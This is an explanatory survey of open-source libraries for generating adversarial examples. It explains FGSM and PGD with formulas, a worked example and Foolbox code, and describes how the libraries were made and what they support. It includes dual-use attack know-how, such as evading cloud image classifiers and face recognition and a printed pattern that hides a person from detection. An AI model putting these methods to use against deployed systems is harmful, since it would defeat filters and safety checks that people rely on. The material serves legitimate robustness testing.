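# Open-source libraries for generating adversarial examples, and how they compare

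## Adversarial examples and what an attack library does

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the standard case, a program changes the brightness of many pixels in a photograph by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier that recognised the original mislabels the altered version. An attack is the algorithm that searches for such an alteration. An attack library is a software package, usually open-source, that collects many attacks with a common interface so that people can test how easily their own models fail.

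Adversarial examples predate deep learning. By 2004 researchers had found them for the linear classifiers in spam filters, according to a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and produced such inputs for every network they studied. They also compared these alterations with random noise on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixels that range from 0 to 1, the digits became hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Alterations about a sixteenth of that size, computed for the particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

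### The search as an optimisation problem

Write x for the input, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1 (pixel brightnesses, for instance), y for its correct label and θ for the model's parameters. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on x: the loss is low when the model is confidently right and high when it is wrong. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss. An attack leaves θ alone and adjusts the input to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pose the attacker's task as a maximisation over a set of permitted changes δ. With the constraints most attacks use, it reads:

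> maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The first constraint is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 is the number of features changed. A typical budget for images is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The second constraint is that every colour value must stay within that scale, so that the result is a valid image.

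An adversarial perturbation must leave the input's correct label unchanged, and keeping its ℓp norm small only roughly guarantees this for images. Mądry and colleagues leave better measures of perceptual similarity to future work. The norm is a worse proxy in other fields. Altered malware must still run, and NIST cites work on network traffic and phishing in which attacks designed for continuous data such as images produced inputs that could not exist.

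*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack implementations, describes the attacker as having two conflicting goals, which are to cause the worst possible error and to make the smallest possible change. Most attacks resolve this conflict in one of two ways. Fixed-budget attacks search for any error that a change of size ε or less can cause, while minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error.

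Szegedy and colleagues started with the minimum-norm version. They looked for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the model classify x + r as a label l chosen by the attacker, while keeping x + r in the valid range. The classification condition is hard to optimise directly, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), using the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS and searching over the constant c. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but neural networks are not convex, so the result is an approximation and the true smallest change may be smaller.

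That first attack was also targeted, meaning that the attacker picks a specific wrong label in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The formulas differ only slightly, in that a targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen label while an untargeted one raises the loss for the correct label.

### What the attacker controls and what the attacker sees

The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the inputs to a finished model. NIST separates these from poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters before anyone uses the model. Other attacks extract information from the model without changing its answers. In model extraction, the attacker learns about the model's architecture or parameters, possibly well enough to copy it. In privacy inference, the attacker learns about the training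 data, such as whether it included a given person's record. NIST classifies both as privacy attacks. Researchers use the word "adversarial" for all of these attacks, but only evasion produces adversarial examples in the sense above.

Evasion attacks differ in how much of the model the attacker can see. NIST defines white-box attacks as those where the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data. For an attack library, a white-box attack is only one that needs the model's gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one number per input feature, which is how fast the loss would rise if that feature increased slightly. Few real attackers have white-box access, but testers use it to see what a worst-case attacker could do.

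A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. If these include confidence scores, a score-based attack can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. A decision-based attack needs only the final label. The first of these, the Boundary Attack, starts from an input the model already gets wrong and takes a random walk along the boundary between right and wrong answers. The main drawback of black-box attacks is the number of queries they need, which recent methods typically keep below about a thousand. NIST also describes a range of gray-box settings between white-box and black-box, such as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters.

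Attackers can also make few or no queries to the target by building a substitute model, attacking that with full access, and hoping the resulting examples also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this transfer between six small MNIST models. Examples made for one linear classifier caused an error rate of 87.1% on another that differed only in its regularisation, while the rate for some other pairings was 2%.

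Real attackers often use none of these methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation.

### FGSM and PGD

Two gradient attacks turn up in almost every library. The older is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

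> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Close to x, the loss is roughly a linear function of the change δ: L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL(x). An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets each feature change by up to ε independently of the others. The linear approximation therefore increases most when every feature changes by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. This change is ε · sign(∇ₓL(x)), so the attack needs one gradient computation.

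With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the fast gradient sign method made a simple linear (softmax) classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered test digits. A more capable type of network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable to such attacks because they behave too much like linear models. If a linear model has n weights of average size m, changing every feature by ε can shift its output by εmn. Because images have many features, the total shift can be large even though no single feature changes by more than ε.

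A network is only roughly linear, though, and one long step can overshoot or head in a direction that stops being useful halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each:

> xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))]

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which maps a point to the nearest point in the allowed region.

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original input.
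2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project. With an ℓ∞ budget this is plain clipping: a feature more than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of the budget, and one outside 0 to 1 goes back into the valid range.
5. Return to step 2 until the set number of steps is up. A careful tester then restarts from other random points and keeps the best result.

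Without the random start, this is the basic iterative method, an earlier attack that many libraries list separately.

PGD may not find the strongest adversarial example, because the loss has many local peaks and a gradient method can get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were close together without outliers, although the peaks themselves were far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better peaks than PGD does. Their evidence is limited to these five small images, and they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist.

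### A worked example

A classifier with three features is small enough to attack by hand. Let it compute the score

> s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.6

and answer "positive" when s is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) scores 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.15, so the answer is "positive", and suppose that is correct.

Raising the loss here means lowering the score, so the signs of the loss gradient are the opposite of the signs of the weights, or (−1, +1, −1). FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves the input to (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). The new score is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.20, and the label flips. The drop of 0.35 is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 3.5. FGSM is exact for a linear classifier, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out for logistic regression, because no other change of at most 0.1 per feature lowers the score further. By contrast, if each feature moved up or down by 0.1 at random, only two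 of the eight combinations would push the score below zero.

PGD reaches the same point more slowly. The table follows a run that starts at the original input, with steps of α = 0.04.

| Step | After the gradient step | After projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.15 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.54, 0.46) | (0.46, 0.54, 0.46) | 0.01 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58, 0.42) | −0.13 |
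| 3 | (0.38, 0.62, 0.38) | (0.40, 0.60, 0.40) | −0.20 |

The third step overshoots the budget, and the projection brings the perturbation back within it. On a real network the gradient would change direction between steps, which is why the attack takes several.

For the same input, a minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary. Each unit of ℓ∞ change can lower the score by 3.5, so the smallest change in that norm is 0.15 / 3.5, or about 0.043, and a slightly larger one flips the label. In ℓ2 the smallest change is 0.15 divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, or about 0.065. In ℓ1 it is 0.075, all applied to the first feature because that one has the largest weight. DeepFool, a well-known minimum-norm attack, applies the same division to a neural network. It treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to where the nearest boundary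 would be, and repeats.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

For a whole test set, the attack success rate at budget ε is the share of inputs for which the attack found a misclassified version within ε. Robust accuracy is the rest:

> robust accuracy(ε) = 1 − attack success rate(ε)

At ε = 0, the attack cannot change the input, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, the model's score on unaltered inputs. Inputs that the model already gets wrong count as successful attacks. Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 images correctly and 520 of them stay correct under attack. Its robust accuracy is 52%, and the attack's success rate, as *AttackBench* defines it, is 48%. Counting only the 940 images that were classified correctly before the attack would give a success rate of about 45%.

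Robust accuracy falls as ε grows. A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε, because it returns a distance for each input and the tester can count how many distances exceed each ε. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for every ε. Testers often report minimum-norm results as a median distance, which is the budget at which the model fails on half the inputs. Cinà and colleagues object that a success rate at one budget cannot be compared directly with a median distance, and that neither measures how far the attack fell short of the best possible attack.

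If an attack fails on an input, a better attack might still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

### What a library adds to the formulas

FGSM fits on one line, but a shared library makes results comparable. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which describes CleverHans, the first such library, argues that when everybody writes their own attacks, readers cannot tell whether a high score comes from a robust model or from weak attack code. Published formulas don't solve this problem, because they can contain errors. The report's own formula for FGSM leaves out the sign function, so anyone who implemented it as printed would get a different attack, with steps that depend on the size of the gradient.

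*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), which introduced the library of that name, breaks the task of generating adversarial examples into parts that most later libraries also have in some form.

The first part is the model. The library encloses the user's network in a wrapper, a layer of code that gives every attack the same calls for predictions and gradients, whatever software the network runs on. The second part is a criterion that defines success. The default is misclassification, but a user can instead require that the model predict a particular label, that the correct label drop out of its top k guesses, or that the correct label's probability fall below a threshold. The third part is a distance measure, which gives the size of the change to the input. The fourth is the attack algorithm, which takes the first three parts along with an input and its label, and produces the fifth,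 the adversarial perturbation.

Keeping the parts separate lets a user swap one without changing the others. The 2017 version of Foolbox had a wrapper that combined one model's predictions with another's gradients, which let users run a transfer attack or use a gradient attack on a model that has no gradients. That version also turned FGSM into a minimum-norm attack by searching for the smallest step that worked. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes a rewritten library that runs the same attack code on models from three deep-learning frameworks, the software people use to build neural networks.

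All this takes about ten lines of Python. The code below is condensed from one of Foolbox's example scripts. It attacks ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, in the PyTorch framework.

```python
import eagerpy as ep
import foolbox as fb
from torchvision.models import resnet18

net = resnet18(pretrained=True).eval()
prep = {"axis": -3, "std": [0.229, 0.224, 0.225], "mean": [0.485, 0.456, 0.406]}
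model = fb.PyTorchModel(net, bounds=(0, 1), preprocessing=prep)
images, labels = ep.astensors(*fb.samples(model, dataset="imagenet", batchsize=16))

epsilons = [0.0, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01]
raw, clipped, success = fb.attacks.LinfPGD()(model, images, labels, epsilons=epsilons)
robust_accuracy = 1 - success.float32().mean(axis=-1)
```

The `PyTorchModel` line creates the wrapper, which specifies that valid pixels run from 0 to 1 and that inputs must be shifted and rescaled for the network. The wrapper rescales the image after the attack has altered it, so ε is in ordinary pixel units. A user who rescaled the images before the attack would unknowingly set a different limit on the perturbation.

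The attack call returns three values. `raw` holds the attack's direct output, which for some attacks may exceed the budget, and `clipped` holds the same images cut back to fit it. `success` is a table of true and false values with a row for each budget and a column for each image. Averaging along a row gives the success rate, and the last line subtracts that from 1. The script demonstrates the method, but a serious test needs many more images, because with 16 the result can only change in steps of 6.25 percentage points.

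The short call `LinfPGD()` also hides settings that the library has chosen for the user. According to Foolbox's documentation, the default is 40 steps of size ε/30 from a random start. Those steps can move a feature by at most 1.33ε, but the allowed interval is 2ε wide, so a feature that starts near the wrong end cannot reach the other. On the three-feature classifier above with ε = 0.05, FGSM flips the label every time (0.15 − 0.175 = −0.025), while PGD with the default settings fails from about a third of uniformly random starting points. Two or three restarts, or more steps, would mostly fix this. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows that a supposedly stronger attack can do worse than a weaker one purely because of its settings.

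Rauber, Brendel and Bethge ask anyone who publishes results from Foolbox to report the version number, the inputs, the attacks, any non-default settings, the criterion and the distance measure. They also advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change any of them found for each input.

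## The libraries, who made them and for what purpose

Academic researchers wrote Foolbox, but companies made many of the other attack libraries. Staff at OpenAI, Google, IBM, Baidu, Huawei and the Royal Bank of Canada's research arm have all written and released open-source attack code. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for such tools. They started with 11 from an older comparison, ran 43 search terms, screened 334 more candidates by hand and ended with 28, the earliest from 2016. By their count, 89.1% of the attacks these tools support are evasion attacks. They kept at most ten results per search, so their catalogue has gaps. It omits Huawei's MindArmour and the academic Adversarial Library.

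Owotogbe and colleagues also label each tool by origin. They report that 78.57% come from academia and 17.85% from industry, which would be 22 and five tools, but in their list they label 20 as academic and seven as industry. The seven are IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), AdvBox, AdverTorch, URET, Microsoft's Counterfit, and two tools for language models, PromptBench and LLMart. They don't label CleverHans as industry, although OpenAI helped start it.

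A library can belong to a company because the company's employees wrote the code, or because the company owns the copyright or the repository, paid for the work, or decides which changes go in. Most of these libraries belong to the same group in all these senses, but CleverHans and ART don't.

### Who owns CleverHans and ART

The CleverHans repository dates from 15 September 2016, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In *cleverhans v0.1*, Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) describe the library as a collaboration between OpenAI, where Ian Goodfellow worked, and Pennsylvania State University, where Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel worked. Google paid for Papernot's PhD fellowship but was not yet a partner, and the US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the research. The copyright notice in the version 1.0.0 documentation names only OpenAI and Penn State.

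Goodfellow and Papernot later joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and the code also moved between GitHub accounts. The CleverHans mailing list still points to a repository in OpenAI's account, while the installation notes for AdverTorch, a later library, point to one in the account of TensorFlow, Google's deep-learning framework. The code is now in the account of the CleverHans Lab, which Papernot leads at the University of Toronto.

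The current README file, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists Google, OpenAI, Penn State and the University of Toronto as copyright holders. It also lists 47 people who each contributed at least 100 lines of code, eight of them at Google Brain and none at OpenAI. This understates OpenAI's part, because the list gives one employer per person and Goodfellow appears under Google. Goodfellow and Papernot together made about half of the project's 2,476 commits (saved sets of changes).

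ART came from IBM. All twelve people who wrote *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) worked at IBM Research or had been interns there. In 2020 IBM gave the library to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's organisation for open-source AI projects. The foundation's later account dates the move to June, while the project's website, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, dates it to July. LF AI (2020) announced on 22 September that the legal formalities were complete. The repository moved from IBM's GitHub account to LF AI's *Trusted AI* account, and the project came under what the foundation calls vendor-neutral governance.

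ART joined the foundation as an incubation-stage project and later graduated. The foundation's announcement dates the graduation to December 2021, while Owotogbe and colleagues give February 2022. LF AI & Data, as the foundation was later named, lists the graduation criteria as wide adoption, a steady flow of contributions from several organisations, and documented, open decision-making. The criteria don't cover whether the attacks work correctly. Graduation made the project eligible for a voting seat on the foundation's technical council.

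IBM continued to lead ART's development after the donation. Beat Buesser of IBM Research was project leader when ART graduated and took the seat on the council. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* project page, which mentions the donation, describes development as led by IBM's own team. VentureBeat reports that IBM developed ART as part of a programme by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on deception of AI systems. The Linux Foundation's statistics page for the project, LFX Insights' *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, lists contributors from 126 organisations but only three active maintainers who can merge changes.

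Owotogbe and colleagues label CleverHans academic and ART industry, although neither library formally belongs to a company any longer. The labels fit who has led each project recently, but they are a poor guide to where the code came from, since the largest contributor to CleverHans worked first at OpenAI and then at Google.

For most users the licence matters more than the owner, who mainly controls the official version that people get when they install the package by name. CleverHans and ART use the MIT licence, and AdvBox and MindArmour use Apache 2.0. Both licences let anyone copy, change and sell the code, so other people could continue one of these libraries if its maker stopped. AdverTorch uses the LGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version of the library to share its source on the same terms.

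### Reference code for researchers: CleverHans and AdverTorch

CleverHans is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. The library's creators saw a parallel with models that score well on test data without understanding the task. They wrote it so that model developers could use adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. They also wanted researchers to be able to measure robustness with the same attack code as everybody else.

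Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel promised too much for CleverHans as a benchmarking tool. They wrote that researchers who used it could be assured that high accuracy on a benchmark meant a robust model. But FGSM was the only attack they listed for the first version, and a model can withstand its single gradient step and still fail against PGD. Their rule for version numbers was more useful. The first digit must go up if a bug fix would change a benchmark result, so that readers know older scores may no longer be comparable. CleverHans has since gained many attacks, but it still covers only evasion and defences against it.

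AdverTorch has a similar purpose and a single corporate owner, the Royal Bank of Canada, whose 2018 copyright notice appears in the documentation. It comes from the bank's research arm, Borealis AI, whose successor, RBC Borealis, still lists it among its open-source tools. Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) write in *advertorch v0.1* that the library is for research on adversarial robustness, and nothing in their report concerns banking. They wanted simple and consistent calls, short reference implementations, and enough speed for adversarial training, where an attack must run at every training step.

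AdverTorch's design suits people who invent attacks. Each gradient attack has three separate components: a function that runs the model, a loss function, and a routine that alters the input. The routine doesn't depend on how the other two work. The library's feature attack, for example, runs the same loop as PGD, but its model function returns the values in one of the network's inner layers instead of class scores, and its loss is the squared distance between those values and the ones that a second image produces. The attack therefore alters an image until the network represents it internally much like the second image. A researcher can also search for one change that makes model A misclassify an image and makes model B represent it like another image, without rewriting the search.

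AdverTorch covers only evasion. It also contains several filters that clean up an input before it reaches the model, and an example script for adversarial training. Ding and colleagues supplied training methods as examples because the methods had too many variants to fit a common interface.

### Tools for people who build systems: ART and MindArmour

Nicolae and colleagues intend ART for researchers who run large experiments and developers who deploy machine-learning applications. The developers' needs explain much of how the library grew. Most attack libraries began with neural networks and images, but IBM's business customers often keep their data in tables and use other models, such as decision trees. Version 1.0 therefore extended ART to those models. IBM also offers ART through its commercial data platform, Cloud Pak for Data, so it had a business reason to support what its customers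 use.

IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* announced a defence against poisoned training data. Version 1.0 had many evasion attacks and a method for detecting poisoning, but no attacks that extract a model or reveal its training data. Version 1.4, from 2020, was the first to cover all four of these threats, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* release post.

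That version brought three kinds of privacy attack:

- Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Attribute inference starts from a record known to be in the training data and uses the model, together with some of the person's details, to work out a missing one, such as their salary.
- Model inversion reconstructs a typical training example for each class. IBM demonstrated it on handwritten digits.

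ART includes these attacks because companies that have to protect personal data want to know what their models reveal. IBM cites data-protection rules as a reason for its customers' interest. The attacks make ART the broadest of the general-purpose libraries, though most of that breadth is irrelevant to someone who only wants to measure robust accuracy.

Huawei's MindArmour, later renamed MindSpore Armour, also goes beyond evasion, but it serves a narrower group. Its README describes it as a toolbox for users of MindSpore, Huawei's deep-learning framework (Huawei, *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target*, 2022). One of its three modules tests and improves resistance to adversarial examples. Another does fuzz testing, a software engineering method that generates many altered inputs and looks for failures. The third evaluates and protects the privacy of training data. Huawei already had a framework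 to promote, and a security toolbox makes the framework more complete. IBM had the opposite incentive and presents support for every popular framework as a way to keep users from being locked into one.

### AdvBox and attacks on real services

AdvBox comes from X-Lab, Baidu's security laboratory, and its makers presented much of the work at security conferences such as Black Hat Asia and DEF CON China. In *Advbox*, Goodman, Hao and colleagues (2020) complain that neither cloud providers nor traditional security companies pay much attention to adversarial attacks. They wanted to show that such attacks threaten products people already use. Baidu describes AdvBox as a family of tools, which includes a detector of adversarial examples, a data-poisoning project and a command-line program that generates adversarial examples without any coding.

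The core attack code, a component called AdversarialBox, contains the six standard attacks and is based on the first version of Foolbox. Baidu mostly added targets for the attacks.

One target is the commercial image recognition services that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others sell over the internet. A customer sends a picture and receives labels. An attacker has no access to gradients and pays for queries, so black-box methods are the only option. Baidu lists talks by the team on transferring adversarial examples to cloud image classifiers and to a service that detects pornography. A further paper from the team found that cloud classifiers fail even on affine transformations, which are simple geometric changes such as rotation and stretching. This affects how such services should be tested, because an attacker who can get past a filter by rotating a picture doesn't need an optimiser. A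 companion project called Perceptron so tests models with blur, noise, brightness changes, rotation and simulated bad weather, as well as with an optimised attack.

Another target is face recognition. Goodman and colleagues attacked FaceNet, which turns each face into a list of numbers and compares people by the distance between their lists. An ordinary attack raises a classification loss, but face recognition may have no fixed set of classes, so they replaced that loss with the distance between two faces and left the rest of the gradient attack unchanged. The attack needs full access to the model.

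The best-known demonstration is a "stealth T-shirt" with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from a program that detects people in video. The pattern has to work on cloth that folds and turns in front of a camera, whereas a digital attack can set each pixel exactly. The published pictures show two men, with a black sheet of paper standing in for part of the shirt. The program draws a box around whichever man is not behind the sheet. Goodman and colleagues say that their pattern is smaller than those in earlier work and works better when the cloth folds and turns.

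Goodman and colleagues support the face and T-shirt attacks with only a few pictures. They report no success rates and no control in which a plain sheet of the same size covers the man. The scenarios are useful as demonstrations and starting code, but they don't show how often such an attack would work. The family also includes a service for detecting deepfakes (videos in which software has swapped a person's face), which is a different problem from adversarial examples.

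### The academic libraries

Foolbox, which began in 2017, is the academic library that the others most often build on or test against. It contains only evasion attacks. Torchattacks has the same scope but only for PyTorch models, according to the full title of *Torchattacks* (2020). Owotogbe and colleagues count no defences in either library.

DeepRobust, from Michigan State University, covers more kinds of data. In *DeepRobust*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) objected that CleverHans and AdverTorch concentrated on attacks against image models and neglected defences and graphs. A graph is a network of nodes and links, such as papers that cite each other, and the model predicts the category of a node. A link is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change each one by a small ε. One of DeepRobust's attacks adapts FGSM by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the links and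 changing the link with the largest gradient. Another limits the number of links the attacker may change.

SecML-Torch is the newest of the group, with a first commit in 2023. Three EU research projects and Italy's national recovery plan helped fund it. Its documentation describes it as a library for research on evasion, poisoning and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. Its makers have written only a few evasion attacks themselves, and the library calls Foolbox and Adversarial Library, a collection of attacks for PyTorch, for the rest. They have focused instead on the testing process, with tools for watching an attack as it runs, replacing its parts, and combining several attacks so that each input is scored by its worst result.

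The academic and corporate libraries share people as well as code. Jonas Rauber, the lead author of Foolbox, is on the CleverHans list of contributors. AdverTorch lists Jérôme Rony, who later co-wrote *AttackBench*, and Francesco Croce, who led RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. AdvBox's core comes from Foolbox, and Microsoft's Counterfit builds on libraries such as ART. Two libraries that give the same result may therefore be running the same code, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent implementations.

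### AdversariaLib and the first attack library

CleverHans has a reputation as the first attack library, but Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016), at the University of Cagliari, call their *AdversariaLib* the first open-source library for evaluating the security of machine learning against carefully targeted attacks. They posted their paper in November 2016, a month after the first CleverHans report. But they cite nothing later than 2014 and describe a paper from that year as recent, so they probably wrote the paper and the software about two years earlier.

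AdversariaLib had one attack, which followed the gradient of a classifier's score until the prediction changed. In the group's example, a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s labels an altered 3 as a 7, although the image looks nothing like a 7. The library could also attack a classifier indirectly, using a substitute model trained on that classifier's predictions. It ran on scikit-learn, a collection of mostly conventional learning methods, and on FANN, a small neural-network package.

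The two libraries differ in what they attack, not in how many attacks they offer, since the first CleverHans report also describes only one. AdversariaLib grew out of research on spam and malware filters, while CleverHans worked with the software that deep-learning researchers were already using. If the probable date is right, AdversariaLib came first, and CleverHans was the first attack library for deep-learning frameworks.

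The table lists the libraries by date. For AdverTorch, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and SecML-Torch the year is that of the first commit.

| Library | Maker | First release | Stated purpose | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdversariaLib | University of Cagliari | 2016, probably earlier | Security evaluation of classifiers | Evasion |
| CleverHans | OpenAI and Penn State, later Google; now University of Toronto | 2016 | Reference attacks for comparable benchmarks; adversarial training | Evasion |
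| Foolbox | Academic researchers | 2017 | Measuring and comparing the robustness of models | Evasion |
| ART | IBM; Linux Foundation since 2020 | 2018 | Evaluating and defending models, for researchers and developers | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference |
| AdvBox | Baidu | 2018 | Showing and testing security weaknesses in AI products | Evasion, poisoning; also deepfake detection |
| AdverTorch | Borealis AI (Royal Bank of Canada) | 2018 | Research on attacks, defences and robust training | Evasion |
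| Torchattacks | Academic researchers | 2019 | Attacks for PyTorch models | Evasion |
| DeepRobust | Michigan State University | 2019 | Research on attacks and defences | Attacks on image and graph models |
| MindArmour | Huawei | About 2020 | Security and privacy for MindSpore users | Evasion, fuzz testing, privacy |
| SecML-Torch | Academic researchers, with EU and Italian funding | 2023 | Robustness evaluation and custom attacks | Evasion, poisoning |

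## What it means to support a deep-learning framework

Attack libraries usually list the deep-learning frameworks they support, most often PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. An attack has to get the model's predictions from the framework and, if it is a white-box attack, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Developers have arranged this in five ways, three of which can be described as "supports PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX". The designs differ in speed, in how many attacks work with each framework, and in whether the library can also test models that aren't neural networks.

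### How frameworks compute gradients

Early frameworks such as Theano and the first version of TensorFlow used static graphs. The programmer described the whole computation in advance, and the framework then differentiated, compiled and ran it. PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow 2 use eager execution, in which each operation runs as soon as the program reaches it.

Code for one eager framework still doesn't run in another. Some differences are only in names. For example, PyTorch's `sum` is called `reduce_sum` in TensorFlow. In *EagerPy*, Rauber, Bethge and Brendel (2020) describe how a programmer requests a gradient as the most fundamental difference. In the code below, `loss_fn` takes an input and returns the loss.

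```python
# PyTorch: the gradient ends up stored on x
x.requires_grad_()
loss_fn(x).backward()
grad = x.grad

# TensorFlow 2: a "tape" records the operations
with tf.GradientTape() as tape:
    tape.watch(x)
    loss = loss_fn(x)
grad = tape.gradient(loss, x)

# JAX: differentiate the function, then call the result
grad = jax.grad(loss_fn)(x)
```

In PyTorch, the programmer marks the input `x` as needing a gradient, computes the loss and calls `backward`, which stores the gradient in `x.grad`. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the value already there, so an iterative attack must clear it at every step. TensorFlow records the operations inside a `tf.GradientTape` block and returns the gradient on request. In JAX, `jax.grad` turns the loss function into a second function that returns the gradient.

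An attack's main loop depends on how the framework computes gradients, so a developer who moves PGD from PyTorch to JAX has to restructure the loop as well as rename function calls.

### Attacks for a single framework

The simplest design is to choose one framework and write every attack in it. Up to version 3.1.0, CleverHans did this with TensorFlow. AdverTorch and Torchattacks do it with PyTorch, and MindArmour with MindSpore.

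These libraries need little code between the attack and the model. A user of Torchattacks passes an ordinary PyTorch network directly to the attack, as in `torchattacks.PGD(model, eps=8/255, alpha=2/255, iters=40, random_start=True)`. The computation stays on the graphics processor (GPU), where neural networks normally run. According to Rauber and colleagues, the original Foolbox inspired AdverTorch, which gained speed by working only with PyTorch.

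Researchers cannot use a single-framework library to compare models from different frameworks. A researcher with one defence in TensorFlow and another in PyTorch needs two libraries, and a difference in robust accuracy may then come from the attack code rather than the defences. Rauber and colleagues gave this problem as a reason for writing Foolbox in 2017. Most attack code then ran in only one framework, if it was available at all, and implementations of the same attack differed in many details.

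A single-framework library also depends on the future of its framework. TensorFlow 2 replaced static graphs with eager execution, and CleverHans 4 dropped support for TensorFlow 1. Its developers moved the old library into a separate folder and left the new examples folder empty, according to the README on Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans* page.

### Wrappers that exchange NumPy arrays

Foolbox 1 and 2 kept the attack code independent of any framework. The attacks used only NumPy, Python's standard package for arrays of numbers, and a small wrapper for each framework computed predictions and gradients. One step of PGD then went like this:

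1. The attack holds the current images as a NumPy array in the computer's main memory.
2. The wrapper converts the array to the framework's own format and copies it to the GPU.
3. The framework computes the loss and its gradient.
4. The wrapper copies the gradient back to main memory as a NumPy array.
5. The attack takes the sign of the gradient, moves each pixel and clips the result, all on the main processor (CPU).

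To add a framework, a developer writes methods that compute predictions and gradients. Any attack that needs only those methods then works with the framework. The first Foolbox had wrappers for TensorFlow, PyTorch, Theano, Lasagne, Keras and MXNet, and version 2.1 added one for JAX. ART took the same approach, and AdvBox's core attack code derives from Foolbox 1.

The design also suits models that aren't neural networks. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists wrappers for nine kinds of scikit-learn model, including decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and support vector machines. It also lists wrappers for XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, packages for gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. These models usually work with NumPy arrays already, so their wrappers can be simple.

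Most white-box attacks don't work on tree-based models. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses one of its thresholds and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Tree-based models can still be attacked with black-box attacks or methods designed for trees, such as ART's Decision Tree Attack. ART also has a generic black-box wrapper for models that expose only their predictions. JAX isn't on ART's list of supported libraries, but black-box attacks would still work on a JAX model through this wrapper.

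AdvBox has a similar division. Goodman and colleagues list Caffe2 alongside PyTorch and TensorFlow in their abstract, but later explain that AdvBox reaches Caffe2 models through GraphPipe, a tool that hides the underlying framework. Users can run black-box attacks this way on models from Caffe2, CNTK, MATLAB and Chainer.

### What the copying costs

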